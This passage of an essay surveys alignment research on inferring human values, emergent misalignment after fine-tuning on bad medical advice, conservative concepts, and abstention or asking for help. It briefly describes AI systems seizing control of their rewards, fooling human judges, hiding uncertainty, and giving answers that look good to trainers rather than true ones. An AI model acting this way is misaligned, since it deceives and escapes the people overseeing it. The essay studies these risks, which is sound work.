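To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one side of the data so that the inputs no longer matched. After each shuffle, they chose the best layers again and recalculated the score. They used these results to set a threshold and counted any score below it as zero. The convergence on global measures then largely disappeared. The networks were still similar in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

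The finding that representations converge locally but not globally isn't settled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so "local but not global" may be the wrong description of the result. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the correction for choosing the best layer can itself make the global trend disappear, so global convergence remains an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a similarity score can't establish what a representation represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a network state occurs for every dog and also for foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, with no errors.

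The problem for model selection is again the edge case, because two networks may agree on the neighbours of every input anyone has tried and still give a new technology different neighbours. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data. Any agreement between networks trained on human photographs and writing might therefore reflect how people record the world.

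### Telling preferences from errors

Even an AI that could predict a person perfectly would have to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it before it could help them. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simplicity won't separate the two.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person if p(R) is the policy they follow. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Mindermann and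 Armstrong assume that the AI already knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't rule out any more pairs.

Take a smoker who turns down cigarettes in the morning and smokes one after dinner. All of these pairs predict exactly that:

| Reward function | Planner | What an AI maximising the reward would bring about |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for declining, −1 for smoking | Picks the best action in the morning and the worst after dinner | He never smokes |
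| −1 for declining, +1 for smoking | Picks the worst action in the morning and the best after dinner | He smokes on both occasions |
| 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the best action | He carries on as before |
| −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the worst action | He smokes in the morning and declines after dinner |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows his routine | Anything at all |

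Most people would choose the first row, in which he wants to stop and gives in after dinner. The second row reverses every sign in the first. Mindermann and Armstrong call pairs like those in the last three rows degenerate.

The proof builds the unwanted pairs from any other compatible pair. Take the shortest program for that pair and let K be its length. Running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the smoker's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into the reward function "1 for whatever this policy does" and attach a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. The third row therefore has a program of at most K + c bits, where c is the length of those extra instructions, and the fourth and fifth rows work the same way. The starting pair can be the simplest compatible one, so the degenerate pairs are always within c bits of the minimum. Reversing both signs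 also takes only a few instructions, so the first two rows have almost the same complexity, and simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

This assumes a language in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as the single symbol 0, but they would already have to know the sensible pair.

Choosing the wrong pair can lead to very high regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. If nothing restricts the reward function, then whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Mindermann and Armstrong take this result from work by Everitt and colleagues.

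They conjectured, but did not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and gave three arguments. First, a full account of someone's planner has to quantify their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The account would have to specify by how much, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes, so the sensible pair must also specify whose judgements it is based on. Third, people have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

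None of these is decisive. A pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, as a page of physical laws may be the shortest way to generate a universe. The argument may also prove too much, because one could split the history of the universe into an empty beginning and a single law listing everything that happens next, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. However, any split that yields the right history is good enough for predicting events, whereas the behaviour of an AI that will maximise R depends on where the split falls. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains that attributing preferences to people to predict them is a different task from working out those preferences to satisfy them. The result about reversed signs holds either way, because it doesn't rely on the conjecture.

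A designer could exclude the degenerate pairs one at a time, but others almost as bad would remain, and by the end the designer would have more or less written down the sensible pair by hand. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which it cannot learn from any amount of observation. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

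### The slot labelled "values"

Paul Christiano had made a similar objection in 2015, replying to Cannell under Sotala's post. Cannell's plan was to train a large model to explain human behaviour, with one part serving as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The AI would then adopt that part and pursue it with better predictions and longer plans. He thought a few hundred lines of code would be enough to set this up, given unlimited computing power.

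In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano discusses an idealised version of the problem, in which we have unlimited time and know exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. He asks whether we could then work out which outcomes are good, a question on which he had seen no meaningful progress. Christiano pointed out that treating people as imperfect maximisers gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of their decisions from the bad part.

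Christiano objected to Cannell's plan because the simplest accurate model of a person directly models the many particular processes that shape human behaviour, rather than combining a utility function with a planner. If the designer requires a separate component for values, the simplest model will include one in name only. Its "utility function" can run the real model of the person, predict what the person is about to do, and assign a high value to that. This is the third row of the table, and Christiano did not expect good results from giving such a function to a more powerful AI.

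Allowing for random error doesn't fix this problem. If the model is "rational behaviour plus noise", the noise has to account for everything people overlook for lack of time to think, and Christiano suspected that the noise part of the model would be as complex as the brain. The learned utility function might then be a handy rule for explaining some small part of what people do.

Cannell replied that unlimited search would find the best possible account of human behaviour within the framework he imposed, and that this would probably be good enough. He also hoped for a simple principle that extends well, such as that people prefer to control their future experiences. But finding the best explanation of behaviour causes the problem, because a slot that merely repeats the behaviour explains it perfectly. Christiano did think an AI could learn to predict how a person would answer if asked whether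 things seemed to be going well, and most of his work relied on such abilities.

### A narrow and a general solution to the same data

The smoker's five pairs are a thought experiment, but researchers have compared two real solutions to the same training data, one that people would expect and one that nearly everyone would reject. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. Betley's group had found the same emergent misalignment with insecure code. Misbehaving on both kinds of question is the general solution, while the narrow solution would be to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally.

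Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine was surprisingly hard. The researchers added good advice from other fields, but the model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. To eliminate misaligned answers to general questions, they had to reduce the bad advice to a twelfth of the examples, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

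The researchers succeeded with a KL penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, in this case the original chat model. They had GPT-4o write parallel examples of good and bad advice in fields such as finance, and applied the penalty only to those. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could also seem to pass, but scaling up the changes from fine-tuning brought the broad misalignment back, because the model had still learned the general solution, only too weakly to notice.

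Soligo and colleagues trained each solution as a single vector added to the model's internal activity, and also as LoRA adapters (small add-ons to the model's weights) of two sizes. All of them acted on the 24th of the model's 48 layers.

They first measured efficiency, meaning how low the training loss gets for a given size of change. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the resulting loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution typically reached its lowest loss only with a larger change, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's.

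They next tested stability under noise by replacing each learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random and at right angles to x. For example, ε = 0.6 gives 0.8x + 0.6y. The narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level.

Further training on the bad medical advice, starting from the narrow solution but without the KL penalty, made the model drift back to the general solution.

A general model that gives bad advice on everything can, surprisingly, fit bad medical advice better than a narrow model that gives bad advice only on medicine. One explanation from the researchers' side, in the discussion under the post, was that the narrow model has to detect when a question is medical, and failing to do so raises the loss sharply. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability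 of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow model gives it 0.95 in 95 per cent of cases, but in the rest it misses the medical context and gives the bad answer only 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.90, but so is its average loss, at 0.39.

One commenter doubted that a language model would ever fail to recognise a medical question, and suggested that training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a complicated one. Another thought the data were partly responsible, because GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and such an instruction may be easier to learn than a conditional rule. The researchers said they still had to explain why the general solution is more stable.

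In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a better solution without a penalty on behaviour in other fields. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general behaviour than the other. The differences were small, and shrank as they tested on more questions. Either all the runs reached the same solution or they reached different ones that were all broadly misaligned. The study covered only one model and one dataset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with results of this kind. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect came from differences in response length.

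In the experiments by Soligo and colleagues, the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one, whereas the polynomial curves all fit equally well. The general solution also requires a smaller change to the model, so a penalty on the size of the change would usually add to its advantage. It may not look simpler when described in English, since people find it natural to suppose that someone could give bad medical advice without admiring dictators. But description length depends on the language used, and a pretrained model's language is whatever its earlier training made easy to express. If that includes general malice, as Wang and colleagues suggested, then "malicious, but only about medicine" is the longer description, and a stronger preference for simplicity would push the model towards the extrapolation that people reject.

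## Narrow concepts and declining to answer

The simplest rule that fits a set of examples often covers many other cases, and a preference for simplicity doesn't limit how many. To exclude strange cases, a designer can prefer rules that cover few cases, or have the system decline to answer when the examples don't determine the answer.

### Counting the members of a rule

In *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should learn conservative concepts, which are simple categories that include as few new cases as possible. In his example, one person has a set of numbers in mind and another asks whether each of seven numbers belongs to it. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no for 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and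 "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower still but slightly more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible but is not simple.

The size principle, from the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts, gives a way to calculate how much narrowness should count. Suppose someone draws the positive examples at random from the concept. If a rule has |h| members, each draw has a probability of 1/|h|. As *The Number Game & the Size Principle* explains, n independent draws then have a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. For the numbers from 1 to 100, the four rules compare as follows:

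| Rule | Members | Probability of the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The odd numbers from 3 to 19 beat all odd numbers by about 950 to 1, although both rules fit every answer. The primes beat the odd numbers from 3 to 19 by 2.7 to 1. The bare list beats the primes by about 9 to 1, but a learner that chose it could never recognise a new member, so the prior has to prevent this choice. A number from 1 to 100 takes about 6.6 bits to write down, so the list takes about 27 bits. With a prior that halves for every extra bit, the primes beat the list if their rule takes fewer than about 23 bits.

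If we leave out the list and give the other three rules equal prior weight, then after the four examples the primes have 73 per cent of the weight, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 have 27 per cent, and all odd numbers have 0.03 per cent. All three rules include 7. The learner gives 9, which is odd but not prime, a probability of 27 per cent, and it gives 99 a probability of about 1 in 3,600. The more members a rule has, the less weight it gets. If the numbers ran up to a million, the rule "all odd numbers" would have 500,000 members, and the odd numbers from 3 to 19 would outweigh it by about 10¹⁹ to 1.

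These figures assume that someone drew the examples from the concept, but in Yudkowsky's story the second person chose which numbers to ask about. Each of the four rules then predicts all seven answers with certainty, so the sizes of the rules don't affect how well they fit, and any preference for narrow rules has to come from the prior. A teacher who picks examples to show what a concept means comes closer to Tenenbaum's assumption.

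Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, argue that a doctor learning which hormone levels are healthy and a robin learning which worms are good to eat can use the same kind of inference. But Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the experimenter made clear that the examples came from the category, but still not consistently. A learner that follows the principle exactly will therefore sometimes extrapolate differently from a person.

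For measurements, a concept's size is its area or volume instead of its number of members. Tenenbaum used a graph of cholesterol against insulin on which the healthy combinations form a rectangle. A rectangle twice as wide and twice as tall as another has four times the area, so each healthy patient who falls inside both is 4 to 1 evidence for the smaller one. Ten such patients are evidence of about a million to one.

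The forum post *Open-Category Classification* proposes a similar penalty for ordinary classifiers. The training loss would penalise misfit, complexity, and the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to any class other than "unknown". The third penalty might cause the classifier to misclassify a few unusual examples, until enough similar examples outweighed it. A commenter pointed out that the designer has to add this penalty to the misfit instead of multiplying the two, because otherwise a classifier could make the product zero by labelling everything "unknown".

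The size term is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests. If the input is a single pixel with 256 shades and the tree labels the darkest 64 "cat", that label covers a quarter of the input space. There are too many possible photographs to count this way, so the post suggests several approximations for neural networks. It proposes trying the penalty first in a tiny input space, but gives no results.

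A bigger problem is that volume is a poor guide to what matters. Tightening a rule by 1 per cent in each of 1,000 dimensions leaves about 0.004 per cent of its original volume. A penalty on volume therefore favours many trivial restrictions, such as stricter limits on the shade of a tortilla, over a single restriction that removes half the region, even if every object in that half is poisonous.

### The burrito problem

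Yudkowsky's burrito problem is to get a powerful AI to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The developers show it five burritos and five other objects. If none of the ten contains poison, the simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't exclude poison, so a burrito with botulinum toxin satisfies it. The developers can add such a burrito as a negative example, but each negative example excludes only a poison that somebody has thought of. The AI's next burrito might contain ricin, and the one after that iodine-131, a radioactive isotope.

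A narrow rule could exclude poisons that nobody has thought of. The five good burritos contain none of these poisons, so a rule that stays close enough to those five excludes the poisons too. The rule still has to allow a sixth burrito that differs from the others in some of its molecules.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the same balance for a system that makes screwdrivers after training on scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make extremely small ones because they are cheaper. If its concept is too narrow, it may report that it can't make any, because it can't copy the originals as precisely as they were scanned. One could train a second system to tell new screwdrivers from the originals, and reward the first for fooling it. But the second system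 may detect differences that the first can't remove, such as a shade of paint the factory lacks. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether concepts between the two extremes form a natural category.

A result can be close to the examples and still be unacceptable. In the old thought experiment about a system whose goal is to produce smiles, a conservative concept might include only the smiles of real people who feel pleasure. Yudkowsky suggests that if the system also planned conservatively, it might produce these smiles with existing drugs such as heroin. He presents this as an improvement on molecular smiling faces, not as a solution.

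A narrow concept also helps only with things the system is supposed to produce. An AI that has to avoid poison needs a broad concept of poison, because a narrow one would leave out any toxin unlike those in its training data.

### Causes and pictures

A poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one in a photograph, so any region in the space of photographs that includes one also includes the other, however narrow it is. Yudkowsky concluded that the boundary has to enclose the causes of the training data, as the AI's model of the world represents them, rather than the images.

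A hypothesis about images fits the training data perfectly, as does a rule that predicts people's labels. Armstrong told AXRP that if an AI learns from videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" will always be the best explanation of its rewards. He thought "happy people" would be not far behind, and well ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, designers might exclude the hypothesis about videos and get roughly what they wanted from the next one. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

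Taylor and colleagues sketch a way to make a system pursue the cause. A person puts a sandwich in a room while the system watches through a camera and a scale, and the system records the resulting state of the world as G. A function φ reduces any state S to a short list of numbers, and the system scores states by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

which is highest when S resembles G in the respects that φ keeps. Everything then depends on φ. Suppose the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The readings match those from a real sandwich, but they would stop matching if the camera moved. The designer can therefore choose φ so that it predicts future readings under different actions, which would probably put the picture and the sandwich far apart.

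That still fails if the system connects its sensors to a virtual world programmed to give the right reading whatever the system does next. Taylor and colleagues respond by considering the moment just before the system enters the virtual world, when it could still have turned round and found no sandwich. That state is therefore probably far from G. If the designer also prevents φ from changing abruptly from one moment to the next, the state just after entry has to be far from G too. They thought the idea was worth exploring, but it still had to be formalised and tested experimentally.

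### Is narrowness anything new?

Some readers of Yudkowsky's article thought a conservative concept was just a classifier with a heavier penalty on false positives, perhaps 100 times the penalty on false negatives, plus a term for complexity. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, and that the hard part is doing so when the training data are ambiguous in ways nobody knows about.

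The number example supports him. "All odd numbers" includes none of 4, 14 and 28, so it makes no false positives on the labelled data, and a hundredfold penalty on false positives has no effect. The penalty would work if the designer also drew numbers at random and labelled them as non-members, because "all odd numbers" would wrongly include half of these, while the primes from 3 to 19 would include only 7 per cent. The readers are therefore right that a standard method can produce a narrow concept, provided that the added negatives include the dangerous cases. Random pixels almost never form a recognisable picture, so they are very unlikely to supply a dangerous case such as a poisoned burrito. Designers can instead search for inputs that fool the classifier and label those. But according to Taylor and colleagues, people may find such strange inputs hard to judge, and networks trained on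 many of them can still be fooled by others.

Christiano (2016) suggested another approach, in which the AI keeps a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and makes the object most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like one. In the number example, the AI would choose 7, 11 or 17 as a new member, because all three are members under every rule left in the mixture. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases.

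Yudkowsky doubted that this would always keep the AI near ordinary cases. If the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones fresh, the object with the highest probability of being a burrito may be fresher than any real one. The AI might also learn how people classify burritos and then design an object whose appearance makes them certain that it is one. He accepted that a rich enough mixture of hypotheses, including ones such as "a burrito can't be too fresh", might solve the problem.

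A few days later, Christiano (2016) wrote that he felt "hopeless" about relying on an AI to extend the concept of a burrito to new data in the intended way. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a particular judge would accept, where the judge is a process that people can actually run. A learner that can identify objects that are definitely burritos will then make those objects because they receive the highest reward, so nobody has to build in conservatism separately. If the judge examines only 1 per cent of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each as the producer does and increase total resource use by only half.

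Yudkowsky questioned whether the judge would know about every poison, and whether the AI could seize control of the rewards. Christiano thought the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. Checking 1 per cent of cases works in training, where the learner makes many burritos and the developers can throw away the bad ones. But once the system is in use, a single disastrous burrito has a 99 per cent chance of going unchecked.

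### Asking when hypotheses disagree

A learner that keeps several hypotheses does not have to choose between them until they give different answers. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of recognising these cases inductive ambiguity identification. The system then abstains, which means it declines to answer or asks a person instead of extrapolating.

One formal version is "knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and compares their answers on each new input. If they all agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, for "don't know", and a person can supply the answer. The learner then discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

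With the three rules from the number example, the learner accepts 7 and rejects 8 without asking. It asks about 9. If the person says no, only the primes remain. If the person says yes, the learner discards the primes and has to ask again when it meets 21. In this simple version, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions. It also never gives a wrong answer, as long as the correct hypothesis was in the original set.

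This counting argument does not depend on where the inputs come from or the order in which they arrive. *Open-Category Classification* criticises KWIK for assuming that all inputs are independent draws from the same source, but Taylor and colleagues say that KWIK relaxes this assumption. The argument supports Taylor and colleagues. Doing without the assumption matters because an AI's own actions change the situations it encounters.

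KWIK is impractical for other reasons. In 2016, efficient algorithms existed only for simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets. The guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis is missing from the set. A variant that tolerates some such cases may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when every hypothesis is linear. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time, but Taylor and colleagues considered this too weak for a system in which a single error could be disastrous.

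### Training a network to disagree with itself

Training an ordinary neural network produces a single hypothesis. Training several copies can produce a set to compare, but they may all rely on the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses this by training several hypotheses to differ from one another on unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose the labelled photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand so that, as with the wolves in snow, a classifier could use either the animal or the background. The researchers also have unlabelled photographs from the place where they will use the classifier, including some cows on sand. They train one network that ends in several separate output layers, called heads. The training loss is

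Σ (error of each head on the labelled data) + λ₁ Σ (mutual information between each pair of heads) + λ₂ Σ (imbalance of each head)

The first term makes every head fit the labelled photographs. The second reduces the mutual information between heads on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If two heads each answer "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, since either answer reveals the other. Lee and colleagues don't reward disagreement instead because the second head could then use the same feature as the first and reverse the answer. The mutual information is zero when the heads' answers are independent, as they are if one depends on the animal, the other depends on the background, and the unlabelled photographs contain all four combinations equally often. The third term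 keeps the proportion of each answer near an expected value, so that a head cannot label everything "cow".

After training, the algorithm ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, usually 16 in the experiments, and the algorithm keeps the head with the most correct answers. A person can also choose a head without any new labels by looking at which parts of an image affect each head's answer.

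Lee and colleagues tested the method on a set of bird photographs in which every water bird in the training data appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Their method scored 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of separately trained networks. Using a person's labels to choose the better network raised that score only to 36.0 per cent, because choosing between hypotheses helps little when all of them rely on the background. On images of tumours from a hospital that had supplied no labelled data, the method was 90.4 per cent accurate, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five alternatives. It also scored over 75 per cent on Shah and colleagues' joined pictures of digits and vehicles, while other methods did no better than chance.

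On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the method's accuracy on its worst group was 55.0 per cent. A competing method reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers used group labels to adjust its settings, but 40.6 per cent without them. All these tests used classifiers from 2022 or earlier, and none included a case on which people had no verdict.

The method also needs unlabelled examples of the unfamiliar situation. Photographs of cows on sand are easy to get, but none exist of situations that depend on an undiscovered technology. A system could generate such cases using its own model of the world, but a person would still have to judge them.

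### When a concept comes apart

Armstrong's concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations where features that always went together separate, while preserving as much of the concept's meaning as possible. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call this separation model splintering and illustrate it with death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was reasonable because a person whose heart had stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for murder. In this case, extending the concept means redefining death as the death of the brain.

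Armstrong's group built a benchmark for this from pictures of faces. In the training data, the smiling faces had the word "happy" written on them, and the others had "sad". The AI is then shown faces with the wrong word. It has to detect that the expression and the word no longer match, and produce several candidates for what its reward could now refer to. Armstrong told AXRP that limiting the candidates to two was a human judgement, since the pixels would allow many more.

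He explained this with pictures of one digit above another. The labelled examples show either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any part of either digit, such as the left side of the upper one, would also be enough to classify these pictures. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the upper and lower digits can vary separately. If the unlabelled pictures instead mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the halves would be the useful candidate features. The unlabelled data therefore determines which extrapolations the AI considers.

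The unlabelled photographs in Lee and colleagues' method work the same way, so a designer can influence which ambiguities the system detects, but only if the unlabelled data contain the separation that matters. Armstrong started with image classification to get practical experience for his theory, and planned to extend the work to agents.

### Acting under the worst hypothesis

An agent that can't wait for an answer might choose the plan whose worst result is best, across all the hypotheses it still takes seriously. Suppose it gives one model of the world a weight of 95 per cent and another 5 per cent. Plan X scores 10 under the first model and −100 under the second, while plan Y scores 3 and 2. X has the better average, 4.5 compared with 2.95, but a pessimistic agent chooses Y because its worst result is 2.

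In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defined an idealised agent of this kind, with a parameter that sets how many of the less likely models it considers. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has no precedent. The agent can hand control to a mentor, who may be a person. It does so less and less often, and over time it performs at least as well as the mentor. The proof relies on an assumption about the models available to the agent, much as KWIK relies on the correct hypothesis being in its set.

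Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a more recent theory of asking for help. He describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training data shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, and breaking it to find out may do permanent damage. In Plaut's extreme case, an agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. If nothing distinguishes them in advance, no learning method can guarantee a good result.

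In the work he summarises, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current state. The agent measures how similar that state is to those it has met before, and asks when it is too different. The main assumption, called local generalisation, is that knowledge transfers between similar states and becomes less reliable as similarity decreases. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under this assumption, there is an algorithm for which both the number of questions and the regret (the difference between the mentor's expected reward and the agent's) grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. If the number of questions grew like √T, for instance, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps (1 per cent) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1 per cent).

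A later theorem by Liaw and Plaut (2026) doesn't require a mentor. At each step the agent either acts or takes a safe default that gives zero reward. It starts with the information that acting is good in familiar states and that the reward for acting changes gradually as states become less familiar. If the reward is 1 in the most familiar state and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance, then acting anywhere within half a unit of that state can't be harmful. The agent explores outward from there and learns where to stop.

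The burrito problem shows how this can fail. A trace of botulinum toxin makes a burrito deadly but barely changes its composition, so a small distance can mean an enormous loss if the system measures similarity by composition. To choose a measure that places the poisoned burrito far from a safe one, someone must already know much of what people care about, which the system was supposed to learn. Plaut acknowledges that both assumptions will fail in some settings and that it is unrealistic to compute the distances perfectly, as the result with a mentor requires.

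### Tests on games and language models

Experiments on asking for help have had mixed results. Plaut and others used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and went to the right-hand wall.

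They then let the agent hand over to a mentor and compared rules for deciding when it should. The two best rules were to ask when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and to ask at random with a fixed chance at every step. The random rule worked because an agent that had missed the coin stayed in the level longer and so became more likely to ask. It would give no protection if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm. More sophisticated methods, including one that compared the networks in an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. The networks in the ensemble may also all have learned to go right.

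Language models retain some information about when they are likely to be wrong. In a 2025 study, Plaut and colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability of each model's preferred answer. Models not fine-tuned for chat are known to be well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 80 per cent of the time when that probability is 80 per cent. Models fine-tuned for chat were badly calibrated, and more capable ones were no better. But for both kinds, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models.

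For abstention, it matters more that a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones than that its probabilities are well calibrated. If a model gave every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, it would be poorly calibrated, but it could avoid all its errors by abstaining below 0.85. However, someone has to find that threshold using questions with known answers, and it may be wrong for unfamiliar questions. Each question in the study had one correct answer, so the results show little about cases where people disagree or have no verdict.

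Bonagiri and colleagues (2025), whose work Plaut also summarises, tested models that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks each, and another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them to quit in cases such as when they couldn't rule out negative consequences raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The commercial models' safety scores rose more, by 0.64 on average.

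This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test an instruction to be careful without mentioning quitting, so the gain may have come from the reminder about safety. They also didn't choose tasks to differ from the models' training data. Of these three studies, only the one on CoinRun deliberately changed the situation after training, and its results were moderate at best. Plaut accepts that a misaligned system would probably hide its uncertainty, and intends the approach for training systems, not for detecting misaligned ones afterwards.

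### Mistakes that every hypothesis shares

Suppose the person in Yudkowsky's example had in mind the odd numbers from 3 to 19 except 7. The learner's three rules all include 7, so it would count 7 as a member without asking. Further examples such as 11 and 17 would also fit all three rules, so they would not make the learner more likely to ask.

A second hypothesis is more useful when its errors have different causes from the first's. If five classifiers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10 per cent of unfamiliar cases, and their errors are independent, at least one is right in all but 1 case in 100,000. If their errors have a single cause, all five are wrong in the same 10 per cent of cases and never disagree. Copies of a network that differ only in their random start may fall anywhere between these extremes. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour's group trained often disagreed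 on unusual photographs, but on the bird photographs, choosing between two separately trained networks gained almost nothing.

Training the hypotheses to differ reduces the problem only for differences that appear in the unlabelled data. A narrow concept has a similar weakness, because even a small region may contain a dangerous case, and a system that searches hard for the best-scoring member may find it. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could show a person any unusual step in its plan before taking it, but this brings back the problem that the person may not understand what they see.

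Taylor and colleagues say that an ideal learner would notice when none of its hypotheses can model the world well, and flag its own predictions as unreliable. In the example with 7, all three of the learner's rules fit every example so far, so it would have no sign of a problem until it had already made the mistake.

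## Choosing hypotheses that people find plausible

Making concepts narrow and letting a system ask questions both rely on the learner's own hypotheses, so neither corrects a mistake that all those hypotheses share. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed using people's judgements of how plausible each hypothesis is. When nobody specifies a prior, training may favour the network with the smallest weights, the one that gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that copes best when parts of it are switched off at random. Christiano thought none of these preferences comes close to what a person would ideally believe after learning from the same data.

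One result is that networks need far more examples than people do. That alone wouldn't be a safety problem, because developers of safe and unsafe systems would suffer from it equally. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) gives Christiano's two reasons for thinking the wrong prior is also dangerous.

One reason is that a system trained on questions whose answers people can check may not answer uncheckable questions truthfully. It might learn to report the truth, or to give whatever answer would look best to the people training it. Both policies earn the same score in training, and the second may be simpler because it deals only with what people can verify. A later proposal is to penalise the second policy directly. Christiano also feared that if people can build only agents whose goals they can check, other agents that exploit uncheckable information for their own ends will outcompete them.

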